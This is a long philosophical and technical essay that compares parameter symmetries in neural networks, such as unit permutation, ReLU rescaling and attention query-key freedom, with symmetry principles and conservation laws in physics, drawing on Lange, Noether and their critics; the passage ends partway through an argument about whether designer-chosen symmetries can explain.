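# Symmetries Chosen by Designers and Symmetries Fixed by Nature in Scientific Explanation

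## Symmetries in physical laws and in neural networks

In physics and mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that changes something in one respect and leaves it the same in another. Rotating a snowflake by 60 degrees, for example, moves every arm but leaves the outline unchanged. Physicists also apply the idea to equations, and during the twentieth century it became one of their main tools for working out what the laws of nature can be. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers, have symmetries too. An engineer can alter the numbers stored in a network in certain systematic ways without changing any of its answers. These symmetries result from how engineers built the network, and a different design would have produced different ones, whereas nobody chose the symmetries in the laws of electricity.

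### Coulomb's law

Coulomb's law gives the electric force between two small charged bodies. If the bodies carry charges q₁ and q₂ and sit at positions r₁ and r₂, then in suitable units the force is

F = q₁q₂ / |r₁ − r₂|²

with a positive value for a push apart and a negative one for a pull together. Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, uses this law to show what it means for a law to be symmetric. Reverse the sign of every charge, and the top of the fraction becomes (−q₁)(−q₂), which is q₁q₂ again. Shift every body by the same displacement a, and the bottom becomes |(r₁ + a) − (r₂ + a)|², where the two a's cancel. The charges or the positions have changed. The force has not.

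Logic alone does not guarantee that cancellation. Lange imagines a universe with a law that every body with charge q, at distance r from the universe's centre, is subject to a force of q²/r² toward that centre. If we shifted all the bodies but not the centre, the original forces would no longer fit the law. Our own laws single out no such point, but this is a fact about the world that seems like it could have been otherwise.

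A symmetry principle says that the laws of nature as a whole, not just one equation, are unchanged by a given transformation, such as a shift in place or time. Individual laws can still lack the symmetry. Lange counts every logical consequence of a law as a law, so it is also a law that Coulomb's formula holds from noon today onward. This weaker law is not symmetric under shifts in time. A world in which the formula failed this morning could still satisfy it, but shifting that world's history a few hours later would move the failure past noon and violate it. Lange therefore requires only that every law follow from laws that do have the symmetry.

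A law can also have symmetries that the things it governs lack. As Brading and Castellani (2007) point out in *Symmetries and Invariances in Classical Physics*, a chair looks different from different sides, but the laws of mechanics that apply to it have no preferred direction. A symmetry of the laws transforms one possible history into another. For example, rotating a chair's entire fall gives another way in which a chair could fall.

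### A small network from scratch

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Take one with two layers. Its input x is a list of numbers, say the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The first layer consists of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by an incoming weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum itself when the sum is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The second layer multiplies each hidden unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds again. With the incoming weights in a matrix W₁ (one row per hidden unit) and the outgoing weights in a matrix W₂ (one column per hidden unit), the whole network is

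f(x) = W₂·σ(W₁·x)

Most real networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each sum. This complicates the algebra below only slightly, because a hidden unit's bias transforms along with its incoming weights.

Training sets the weights. Engineers first pick a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent then lowers it step by step. At each step a computer works out the gradient g, which records how quickly the loss would rise if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight the opposite way:

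θ_new = θ − η·g

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training does not change the architecture, which engineers choose beforehand: the number of layers, the connections between them, the activation function, and any normalization.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a map φ on a network's weights such that the network with weights φ(θ) gives the same output as the network with weights θ, for every input x and every θ. A change that is harmless only for one trained network or one set of images does not qualify. The weights themselves need not look symmetrical, and a parameter symmetry normally turns one list of weights into a visibly different list that computes the same function.

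### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Nothing in the formula depends on which hidden unit comes first. To see this in the algebra, let P be a permutation matrix, so that P·z contains the entries of z in a new order. Since σ applies the same curve to each entry separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after:

P·σ(z) = σ(P·z)

Now replace W₁ by P·W₁, which reorders the incoming weights, and W₂ by W₂·Pᵀ, which reorders the outgoing weights to match. Pᵀ undoes P, so

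W₂·Pᵀ·σ(P·W₁·x) = W₂·Pᵀ·P·σ(W₁·x) = W₂·σ(W₁·x)

This is permutation symmetry, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen described in 1990. Three distinct hidden units can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so a network with three of them has six equivalent versions, including itself. With 512 hidden units, the number is about 10^1166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10^3498 for a network with three layers of that width and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The paper's upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. It also notes that only the random seed determines which equivalent version a training run produces.

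ReLU brings a further symmetry of its own. For any α above 0,

α·ReLU(z) = ReLU(α·z)

so an engineer can multiply a unit's incoming weights by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without any effect on the output. Suppose a unit's weighted sum comes to 0.5 and its outgoing weight is 2. It contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. Double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing one, and it contributes 1.0 × 1 = 1. This is rescaling symmetry. Each unit can have its own α, and α can take any positive value, so the equivalent settings form a continuous family where permutation gives a finite (if enormous) number of separate copies.

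Normalization produces a symmetry that looks similar but needs no compensating change elsewhere. In batch normalization, the network takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts its average over the current batch of training examples, and divides by its standard deviation over that batch. If the unit's incoming weights triple, the sum, the average and the standard deviation all triple too. As Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) explain in *Neural Mechanics*, the factor cancels, so the outgoing weights can stay the same. This property is called scale invariance, meaning that multiplying a set of weights by a positive number doesn't change the output. According to *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024), most weights in neural networks have this property because a normalization layer follows them, though the output layer's weights usually don't. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning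 by Batch Normalization* (2018) adds another exception, the adjustable scale and shift that batch normalization applies to each unit.

### Attention

Language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, whose central component, attention, has a symmetry that involves no activation function at all. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the score settles how much one token's representation draws on the other's. One matrix, W_Q, turns a token x into a "query", another turns a token y into a "key", and the score multiplies the two together. If x and y are rows of numbers and W_K is the key matrix written on its side, the score is, up to a constant divisor,

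x·W_Q·W_K·yᵀ

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product W_Q·W_K. For any invertible matrix M, replacing the pair (W_Q, W_K) with (W_Q·M, M⁻¹·W_K) leaves every score the same, because M and M⁻¹ cancel in the product.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), the main survey of the subject, includes this example in a long list of symmetries found in the usual building blocks of networks. For transformers, it lists the freedom in queries and keys, a similar freedom in each attention head's value and output matrices, and a permutation symmetry that reorders whole heads. Larger networks inherit the symmetries of their parts, so the list extends to deep networks without new derivations.

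### The commuting rule

The derivations for permutation and for ReLU follow one pattern, in which a transformation passes through the activation function and the next layer undoes it. Suppose that A and B are invertible matrices with σ(A·z) = B·σ(z) for every z. Then

W₂·B⁻¹·σ(A·W₁·x) = W₂·B⁻¹·B·σ(W₁·x) = W₂·σ(W₁·x)

and the weights (W₂·B⁻¹, A·W₁) compute the same function as (W₂, W₁). When B equals A, the transformation commutes with the activation function, and any transformation that does so yields a parameter symmetry. Permutations are an instance, and so are positive rescalings in the case of ReLU. But B may also differ from A. If σ squares its input, then tripling the incoming weights multiplies the unit's result by nine, and the outgoing weights must shrink by nine to make up for it.

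In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) calculate every A for which a suitable B exists, given an activation function, and prove that each such A gives a parameter symmetry in a network of any depth. Residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, restrict the choice of A. The table combines their results with the entry for tanh from Zhao and colleagues.

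| Activation function | Reordering units | Positive rescaling | Sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a purely linear network) | yes | yes | yes, with every other invertible mixing of the units |
| ReLU | yes | yes | no |
| tanh | yes | no | yes |
| Logistic curve | yes | no | no |
| Gaussian bump | yes | no | yes, on the incoming weights alone |
| Power, such as z² or z³ | yes | yes | yes |

The rule does not necessarily find every symmetry. For example, the logistic curve satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so a sign flip also works if the network has biases and the next layer's bias absorbs the extra 1. Zhao and colleagues mention a single unit ReLU(a·x + b), which outputs zero for every x when a = 0 and b = 0, and also when a = 0 and b = −1. No rescaling or reordering turns one of these settings into the other. For tanh networks, however, mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that, under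 known conditions, permutations and sign flips account for every case in which two sets of weights give the same function.

### What an engineer can alter

An engineer can replace ReLU with tanh by changing one line of code. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so scaling its input does not scale its output by the same factor. With tanh, the earlier unit, which has a weighted sum of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2, contributes 0.462 × 2 = 0.924. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one changes its contribution to 0.762 × 1 = 0.762. Rescaling now changes the function the network computes, so it is no longer a symmetry.

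In exchange, the network gains a sign-flip symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of all the unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged at (−0.462) × (−2) = 0.924. The same reversal would reduce a ReLU unit's contribution from 1 to 0. Each tanh unit can be flipped independently, so a network with three hidden units has 8 × 6 = 48 equivalent versions, compared with six from reordering alone.

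Permutation symmetry remains after the switch because both activation functions act on each unit separately and in the same way. It is more robust than rescaling symmetry, but it is still a consequence of design. Lim and colleagues built networks without it, in one version by freezing a different pattern of weights for each unit and in another by using an activation function that mixes the units together. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) follows a common usage in machine learning and calls such changes "symmetry breaking". In physics, that phrase usually means the move from a state that a symmetry leaves unchanged to a state that it alters, so "removing a symmetry" is a clearer name for what Lim and colleagues did.

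Engineers can also add symmetries. Some of the networks tested in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* had an extra normalization step after the output layer to make the output weights scale-invariant like the other weights.

Often, though, nobody has the symmetry in mind. Many language models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, so that the scores reflect word order. This rotation now sits between W_Q and W_K, and M must commute with it or the cancellation fails. If M is itself a rotation, it could previously be any rotation of the query space, but the embedding allows only separate rotations in a set of fixed planes, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains. For queries of 128 numbers, this reduces the independent directions of rotation from 8,128 to 64. *GaugeQuant*, which aimed to use the symmetry to make models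 easier to compress, describes the remainder as too small to be worth exploiting. Some of the freedom outside rotations also remains. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), multiplying a head's queries by a positive number and dividing its keys by the same number still leaves the scores unchanged. Rotary embedding also preserves the matching symmetry between an attention head's content and its output, because that symmetry does not depend on position.

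### Symmetries of the function, the loss and the data

All the symmetries so far preserve the function the network computes. Any such symmetry also preserves the loss, because the loss depends on the network only through its outputs. But the loss can have other symmetries that change the function. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose training objective depends only on the dot products between its outputs for different inputs, which measure how similar those outputs are. Rotating all the outputs together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss stays the same even though the network now gives a different output for nearly every input.

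Other symmetries depend on the data as well as the network. If the corner pixel is black (zero) in every training picture, the weights that multiply it can take any value without changing the outputs on those pictures. Changing these weights would change the output for a picture with a bright corner, so adding such a picture to the dataset can break the symmetry.

Data can also have symmetries. For example, a mirror-image photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, distinguish these from architectural symmetries, which are the parameter symmetries defined above. An arbitrary network may well classify the photograph and its reflection differently, and the invariance of the labels does not by itself show that the weights can change without changing the loss. They also define contingent symmetries, which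 preserve the part of a task imposed so far while letting the function vary, and which a further requirement can remove.

Parameter symmetries are, as Kunin and colleagues put it, "present for any dataset", and this independence from the data makes the comparison with physics tempting. Coulomb's law is symmetric under displacement whatever charges exist, just as a ReLU network has its rescaling symmetry whatever images it trains on.

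### Natural and chosen symmetries

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that physicists treat their symmetries as limits on what the laws can be, whereas a network's symmetries depend on its design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner on how physicists came to treat symmetries this way. Until Einstein's work on special relativity in 1905, he says, they derived principles of invariance from the laws of motion. Afterwards it became natural to derive laws from the invariances and test the laws against them. A symmetry that can play this role is a natural symmetry, one that the world's laws have whatever anyone decides. Rescaling symmetry, which a network loses if someone replaces ReLU with tanh, is a chosen symmetry, one that a made system has because of how people designed it. Designers can produce a chosen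 symmetry with little or no intention of doing so, as rotary embedding shows.

One view is that a symmetry chosen by designers can only describe what a neural network does, not explain or predict it as natural symmetries do in physics. Engineers put the symmetry there, so citing it only restates part of the design in mathematical language, and anything that seems to follow from the symmetry follows from the design. The opposing view is that a symmetry's origin doesn't affect its power to explain. Once engineers have fixed an architecture, its symmetries hold for every dataset and every setting of the weights, so neither the data nor training can remove them. On this view, such a constraint can explain how a network behaves even though someone chose it.

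## How symmetry principles explain and predict in physics

Both of these views assume that natural symmetries explain things, but philosophers of physics disagree about whether and how they do. Most of the debate concerns one example, the connection between symmetries and conservation laws that the mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918.

### Noether's theorem

A conservation law states that some quantity keeps its value while an isolated system evolves. When two skaters at rest push off from each other, they glide apart at speeds that depend on their masses, but their total momentum (mass times velocity, with opposite directions counting as opposite signs) is zero before the push and zero after it. According to Noether's theorem, every continuous symmetry of a system comes with a conserved quantity. A continuous symmetry is one whose transformation can be as small as one likes. A circle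 can turn by a millionth of a degree, for example, but there is no such thing as a slight mirror reflection. Lange lists the classical pairs:

| Symmetry of the laws | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|
| Shift in time | Energy |
| Shift in place | Momentum |
| Rotation | Angular momentum |
| Change to a steadily moving point of view | Velocity of the centre of mass |

Noether's theorem covers systems that have an action, a framework that excludes friction. The action of a motion is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy (a difference called the Lagrangian), added up over time from start to finish. Hamilton's principle, the basic law of motion in this framework, states that systems follow paths for which a slight change makes no first-order difference to the action. A symmetry, in the theorem's sense, is a transformation that leaves the action unchanged.

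Two bodies on a line are enough to show how the connection works. Let U be their potential energy, which depends on their positions x₁ and x₂. The force on each body is minus the rate at which U rises as that body alone moves, so the total momentum p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −(∂U/∂x₁ + ∂U/∂x₂)

If both bodies shift by the same small distance a, the potential energy changes by

ΔU = a·(∂U/∂x₁ + ∂U/∂x₂)

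The bracket is the same in both lines. For charged bodies that obey Coulomb's law, U depends only on the distance between them, so a shift leaves U unchanged, the bracket is zero, and momentum stays constant. In the imaginary universe whose centre attracts every charge, a shift changes U because it moves the bodies nearer to the centre or farther from it, and a body that starts at rest gains momentum as it falls towards the centre.

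The same two lines work in reverse. If momentum stays constant wherever the bodies are, the bracket must be zero everywhere, so a shift cannot change U. Lange works through a derivation of this kind because textbooks leave it out. Physicists can therefore deduce conservation laws from symmetries, or symmetries from conservation laws, yet they usually say that the symmetries explain the conservation laws. Deduction alone can't justify that preference. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, or the height from the shadow and the angle, but nobody thinks that the shadow's length explains the pole's height.

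Harvey Brown and Peter Holland, whom Lange quotes, concluded in 2004 that symmetries don't explain conservation laws or vice versa. In their view the real physics lies in the equations of motion, and both follow from those. Lange agrees that Noether's theorem can't establish which explains which. But Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton were already explaining conservation laws by symmetries in the early nineteenth century, long before the theorem, so Lange looks elsewhere for the direction of explanation.

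### Requirements and by-products

Every cube of gold is smaller than a cubic mile, but only by accident, because nobody has gathered enough gold to make a bigger one. The generalization does not explain why any particular cube is small. Every cube of uranium-235 is also smaller than a cubic mile, but this follows from the laws of physics, since a chain reaction would blow the cube apart long before it reached that size. The two generalizations have the same form, so a reader cannot tell from the wording which one states a law.

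Lange thinks symmetry principles are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose every force law is unchanged by a shift in position. Gravity and the electric force may each happen to have this symmetry, for no common reason, in which case the symmetry principle is a by-product of the force laws. Or it might be that any force that could have existed would have had the symmetry, in which case the principle is a requirement. A by-product is a coincidence among the laws, but it follows from the laws alone, so it is not an accident like the size of gold cubes.

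Conservation laws can also be requirements or by-products, and Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, uses Archimedes' principle to show why this matters. According to the principle, a fluid pushes a submerged body upward with a force equal to the weight of the fluid that the body displaces. The standard explanation concerns pressure, which increases with depth, so that the fluid presses harder on the underside of the body than on its top. Energy conservation gives the same result without any mention of pressure. Use a force F to raise a submerged body of mass M slowly through a distance d. The body gains potential energy Mgd, where g is the strength of gravity. Meanwhile a parcel of fluid with mass m sinks by d to fill the gap, and loses mgd. The work that the force does must equal the net gain:

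F·d = M·g·d − m·g·d

So F = Mg − mg. Without the fluid, the lift would take a force of Mg. The fluid supplies the remaining mg, which is the weight of the displaced fluid.

This calculation gives the size of the upward push but may not explain it. It uses only the fact that gravity conserves energy. If energy conservation is a by-product, it is just a list of facts (gravity conserves energy, electricity conserves energy, and so on). Most of these have nothing to do with floating bodies, and the one relevant fact follows from the law of gravity. But if energy conservation is a requirement, the derivation adds that any forces there could have been would also have conserved energy, which no account of pressure can show. Lange concludes that a derivation from energy conservation can explain without describing a mechanism only if energy conservation is a requirement.

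### Lange's stability test

Lange tries to make precise the vague claim that a law "had to" hold by using counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have been true if something had been different. Surviving more suppositions does not distinguish laws from accidents, because an accident can survive a supposition that a law does not. Suppose all the wires on a table are copper. If copper had been an insulator, the law that copper conducts electricity would have failed, but the accidental fact that the wires are copper would still have held. Defining laws as the truths that survive every supposition consistent with the laws is circular, since it uses the laws to say what a law is.

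Lange avoids the problem by testing whole sets of truths for stability, which he defines without mentioning laws. Each set contains truths about the world, excluding claims about which truths are laws, together with everything that follows logically from them. A set is stable if every member would still have been true under every supposition that is logically consistent with the set.

The fact about gold cubes fails the test. It is consistent with Bill Gates wanting a gold cube larger than a cubic mile, but if he had wanted one, there might have been one. Adding the fact that he doesn't want one doesn't help, because the larger set must then hold under suppositions about whatever shaped his wishes. Lange argues that a set containing even one accident is stable only if it contains every truth, since no false supposition is consistent with all the truths. The laws, by contrast, would all have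 held whatever Gates had wanted, and they form a stable set that leaves out many truths.

One of any two stable sets must contain the other. Suppose otherwise, so that set A contains a truth t that set B lacks, and B contains a truth s that A lacks. Now suppose that at least one of s and t had been false, which is consistent with A and also with B. Because A is stable, t would still have been true, so s would have been false. Because B is stable, s would still have been true. These conclusions contradict each other, so no such sets exist. Lange takes each stable set to have its own grade of necessity. A smaller set is consistent with more suppositions, so its members must remain true under more of them and are necessary in a stronger sense.

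Physicists reason as if some laws were more necessary than others. In 1917 Paul Ehrenfest found that if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, planets would eventually have hit the sun or escaped from it. His argument assumes that Newton's second law, F = ma, would still have held under a different law of gravity. Lange suggests that the second law belongs to a smaller stable set of laws that leaves out the laws of particular forces. Conservation laws also belong to this set if they are requirements.

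Symmetry principles are claims about the laws themselves, so Lange widens the test to include suppositions about what the laws are. A symmetry principle is a requirement, or in his terms a "meta-law", if it belongs to a stable set that leaves out the force laws and even the law of motion. Conservation laws fail this wider test because they would not have held under some suppositions that are consistent with them. As Eugene Wigner pointed out in 1954, if the law of motion had been F = mv, with force proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, the laws could still have been the same at all times and in all directions, but energy and angular momentum would not have stayed constant in general. This supposition is consistent with the conservation laws because they would have held trivially in a universe with a single particle.

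This is why Lange holds that symmetry principles explain conservation laws. The symmetry principle serves as the general law, the law of motion serves as the particular circumstance to which it applies, and the conservation law follows from the two together. A conservation law cannot explain a symmetry principle, because its necessity is weaker. Lange grants that Brown and Holland are right about any symmetry that is a by-product. But the laws of gravity and electricity imply nothing about what other forces would have been like, so if a symmetry is a requirement, the equations of motion and the force laws leave out part of the physics. Lange leaves it to scientists to find out whether any actual symmetry is a requirement.

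### Smith's counterexample and Shi's dilemma

In 2008 the philosopher Sheldon Smith argued that angular momentum can stay constant without any rotational symmetry to explain it. His example is a body that springs pull toward the centre of a plane. Shi, in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?*, sets out the details. Call the body's coordinates q₁ and q₂, write a dot for a rate of change, and choose units so that the mass and the stiffness of the springs are both 1. The usual Lagrangian is

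L = ½(q̇₁² + q̇₂² − q₁² − q₂²)

Rotating the plane leaves L unchanged, and the conserved quantity that goes with this symmetry is angular momentum. But another formula gives exactly the same equations of motion:

L′ = q̇₁q̇₂ − q₁q₂

Rotation changes L′, but a squeeze, which multiplies q₁ by a positive number and divides q₂ by the same number, leaves it unchanged. Smith sees no good reason to treat L as the correct Lagrangian and L′ as a mere trick. If he is right, whether angular momentum is associated with rotation or with squeezing depends on which Lagrangian one picks.

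Shi replies that the quantity conserved under L′ is not angular momentum. Angular momentum is q₁p₂ − q₂p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the momenta that go with the two coordinates, whereas the squeeze gives q₁p₁ − q₂p₂. This reply seems too quick, because Shi's own equations show that under L′ the momentum that goes with q₁ is q̇₂ and the one that goes with q₂ is q̇₁. With these substituted, the squeeze quantity becomes q₁q̇₂ − q₂q̇₁, which is the ordinary angular momentum of a body of mass 1. Shi also points out that a change to complex-valued coordinates turns the squeeze into a rotation, but for a body with real positions the two are different transformations. Smith's example therefore still looks like a problem for anyone who takes rotational symmetry to be a symmetry of the action. It is less of a problem for anyone who takes it to be a symmetry of the equations of motion, because rotation leaves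 those unchanged whichever Lagrangian they come from.

Shi's main objection to Lange starts from the fact that a transformation can be a symmetry of the equations of motion without being a symmetry of the action. Doubling all the distances in the spring example turns one possible motion into another, so the equations keep their form, but it multiplies the action by four. Shi asks which kind of symmetry is meant to explain conservation laws. If it is symmetry of the action, the symmetry and the conservation law each follow from the other, and neither is more stable. If it is symmetry of the equations of motion, the conservation law does not follow from it. That 1 + 1 = 2 is as necessary as any truth could be, but it doesn't explain why F = ma, because F = ma does not follow from it. Shi thinks that symmetries of the equations may be irrelevant to conservation laws in the same way.

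Lange never claimed that a symmetry is sufficient without a law of motion, and he could reply that symmetric equations, together with the existence of an action, lead to a symmetric action. Shi calls this a conjecture, since nobody has shown how to derive the symmetric action in general. The doubled distances show that the derivation sometimes fails. Shi also finds a case in which energy stays constant although the laws single out a time. It comes from the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen's proposal to count the initial quantum state of the universe as a law. Chen's proposal is controversial, and Shi uses it only as an illustration, so the charge of irrelevance is more serious.

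### Symmetries without laws about laws

Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, agrees with Lange that symmetries explain conservation laws but rejects the idea that they govern other laws. Hicks is a Humean about laws: he thinks they summarize events rather than control them. On this view, the laws are the generalizations that best combine simplicity with information about the world. A symmetry principle is another such generalization, specifying which differences between situations do not affect how things behave. Galileo described a ship on which nobody below deck could tell by experiment whether it was at rest or sailing steadily. He could know this before Newton formulated the laws of motion, which suggests that the principle is primarily about ships and cabins and only indirectly about laws.

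Hicks argues that symmetries explain conservation laws because they come from the structure of spacetime. The laws are symmetric under shifts in time because no moment is special, which is a very basic fact. Energy is less basic, since it depends on how bodies move and interact. Deriving energy conservation from the symmetry and the law of motion is therefore like deriving the laws of heat from the behaviour of molecules. Brown has argued that the structure of spacetime comes from the laws of motion, and Hicks accepts that, if so, Brown and Holland are also right that symmetries do not explain conservation laws. The disagreement then becomes one about spacetime, on which physics has some bearing. Hicks objects that Lange instead treats counterfactuals as the most basic facts, so that we have only intuition to judge whether a symmetry would have survived a change in the laws.

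Andersen (2018), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, doubts that each conservation law is really either a requirement or a coincidence. Physicists can use the same law as a requirement in one theoretical setting and as a coincidence in another, where it forms part of a different mathematical structure. Andersen accepts that the two uses differ, but thinks there is no further fact for experiments to uncover. Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels (2023), in *Are all laws of nature created equal?*, separate the claim that some laws are more necessary than others from the claim that some laws govern others, and argue that physics supports the first claim better than the second. One of their examples is the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents two electrons from occupying the same quantum state. On some accounts it is more necessary than most laws, but it concerns particles, not other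 laws.

### Explaining by what would have been different

French and Saatsi (2018), in *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics*, hold that we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, and so how it would have differed if something else had been different. On this account, which doesn't need grades of necessity, a symmetry can explain an outcome because the outcome would have been different without it.

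Their simplest example is a balance, such as a see-saw, which stays level because the turning effects of the forces on its two arms are equal. Here too, each fact can be derived from the other. If the turning effects are equal, a see-saw at rest stays level, and if it stays level, the turning effects must be equal. But whether the see-saw stays level depends on the turning effects, and not the reverse. Someone can tip it by adding a weight to one side, but nobody can change the turning effects by altering its position without applying some force. The explanation also leaves out what is pressing down on the arms, whether children or sacks of sand. It requires only that the two sides match, and the see-saw would have moved if they had not.

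French and Saatsi treat conservation laws in the same way. A planet orbiting a spherical star feels a pull that depends on its distance from the star, not its direction. Its angular momentum therefore stays constant, which keeps the orbit in one plane. If the star were flattened at the poles, the pull would be symmetric only around the star's axis, so only the part of the angular momentum around that axis would stay constant, and the plane of a tilted orbit would slowly turn. Changing the star's shape changes which quantities stay constant, but nobody can reshape the star by changing those quantities directly. This is French and Saatsi's answer to Brown and Holland. That Noether's theorem works in both directions does not settle whether symmetries explain conservation laws, because most of the regularities that physicists use in explanations also work in both directions.

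The account is weaker for the universe as a whole, because nobody can alter the symmetries of the fundamental laws to see what would follow. French and Saatsi reply that physicists extend the reasoning from stars and springs to the laws that cover everything, and that the question "what if the laws had lacked this symmetry?" still has an answer. This is an argument by analogy, and Brown and Holland could accept the reasoning for stars but reject it for the universe. French and Saatsi also admit that their account probably can't explain why gravity and electricity have the same symmetry, and they suspect that this question has no scientific answer. Lange's requirements would explain the shared symmetry, but French and Saatsi object that he assumes from the start that laws govern, which a Humean would deny.

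For Lange, a symmetry explains only if it would still have held had the laws been different. French and Saatsi require only that the outcome would have been different had the symmetry been different. On their account, the roundness of a star explains why a planet stays in one plane, even though that roundness does not constrain any law and many stars are not perfectly round. Their account is therefore at least open to symmetries that an engineer could have left out.

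### Predictions about unstudied forces

The difference between requirements and by-products also affects what physicists can predict. Lange compares a by-product to an imaginary case in which all the other families on his street have two children. If this is a coincidence, it gives no reason to expect two children in the house on the corner, and it doesn't count against even weak evidence that the family there is childless. Similarly, if energy conservation is a by-product, the fact that gravity and electricity conserve energy is no evidence about whether a newly discovered force does. The known forces are evidence about the new one only if energy conservation may be a requirement.

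Physicists have generally treated energy conservation as a requirement. Max Planck wrote in 1887 that it would immediately yield a law for any new phenomenon, and that no other principle could be extended to all of nature with the same confidence. In the first decade of the twentieth century, when radioactive substances seemed to give off energy from nowhere, physicists were reluctant to conclude that energy conservation had failed. Lange takes this reluctance as a sign that they did not think of it as a by-product. They could be reluctant without being certain that energy conservation was a requirement, as long as they took the possibility seriously.

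Predicting the behavior of a force that physicists have already studied requires weaker assumptions than predicting the behavior of an unstudied one. As Lange notes, even if each force conserves energy for its own separate reasons, past observations of gravity are still evidence about gravity in unexamined cases.

### The omega-minus particle

The best-known prediction from a symmetry was of this less demanding kind. In the early 1960s Murray Gell-Mann and, independently, Yuval Ne'eman proposed that the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, has a symmetry called SU(3). In modern terms, the symmetry transformation mixes three types of quark (up, down and strange), and the strong force acts on all three in the same way. If the symmetry holds, particles subject to the strong force must come in families of certain sizes, including eight and ten. By the summer of 1962 physicists knew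 of nine short-lived particles that fitted into a family of ten, leaving one place empty.

The position of the gap fixed the missing particle's electric charge at −1 and its strangeness, a number that tracks how many strange quarks a particle contains, at −3. The known members fell into three groups with masses of roughly 1,230, 1,385 and 1,530 MeV (the proton's is 938), so each step in strangeness added about 150 MeV. Gell-Mann used this pattern to predict a mass of 1,685 MeV for the missing particle, which he called the omega-minus. In 1964 a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York found it in a photograph of particle tracks and measured its mass as 1,686 ± 12 MeV. The modern value is about 1,672 MeV.

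An exact SU(3) symmetry would have given all ten particles the same mass. Gell-Mann's figure depended on both the symmetry and an assumption about how it fails, which was that the masses rise in equal steps. Shi, following the physicist Steven Weinberg, counts SU(3) among the once-cherished symmetries that turned out to be only approximate. Physicists now attribute it to all three quarks being light by the standards of the strong force, although the strange quark is noticeably heavier than the other two. If the strange quark had been much heavier still, the family of ten would not have shown up in the data. On this account, SU(3) is a by-product in Lange's sense, but it still led physicists to a particle nobody had seen. This is consistent with Lange's view of evidence, because the strong force governs the omega-minus as well as the nine particles Gell-Mann worked from.

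### The failure of mirror symmetry

Mirror symmetry is the principle that the mirror image of any possible process is also a possible process. Noether's theorem does not apply to it because it is not a continuous symmetry. Until 1956 most physicists expected every force to obey mirror symmetry, and gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force all seemed to. According to Lange, this was widely considered good evidence that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, obeyed it too. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested whether the weak force did, and proposed experiments to find out.

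Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards carried one of them out with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal whose nuclei spin and give off electrons as they decay. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the spins with a magnetic field. By convention, a nucleus that turns anticlockwise when seen from above has a spin that points up. Wu's team found that most of the electrons left opposite to the spin, which for such a nucleus is down. In a vertical mirror beside it, the same nucleus turns clockwise, so its spin points down, but most of its electrons still go down. The mirror image therefore shows most electrons leaving in the direction of the spin, which does not happen with real cobalt nuclei. The team announced the result in January 1957, and other experiments soon confirmed that the weak force violates mirror symmetry.

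A natural symmetry principle can therefore turn out to be false, even when physicists have good evidence for it. The three other forces gave them a reason to expect mirror symmetry of the weak force only because the principle might have been a requirement on all forces, and it was not. Shi argues against Lange that if mirror symmetry could fail, so could any other symmetry that physicists now regard as a requirement. Lange can answer that mirror symmetry was never a requirement and that physicists were mistaken about it. That answer is consistent, but, as Shi says, we could then know what a requirement would be and still not know that any particular symmetry is one.

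After 1957 many physicists hoped that the laws of physics would at least be unchanged by a mirror reflection combined with a swap of matter for antimatter. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that the decays of particles called neutral kaons violate this symmetry too. French and Saatsi note that any quantum field theory that obeys special relativity must be symmetric when the transformation also reverses the direction of time. Experiments have found no exception to this combined symmetry.

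## Does being chosen by a designer stop a symmetry from explaining?

The view that a network's symmetries can only describe it depends on an argument with three premises:

1. A network's symmetries hold because of its architecture.
2. Engineers could have chosen a different architecture.
3. What people could have chosen otherwise cannot explain as a natural principle does.

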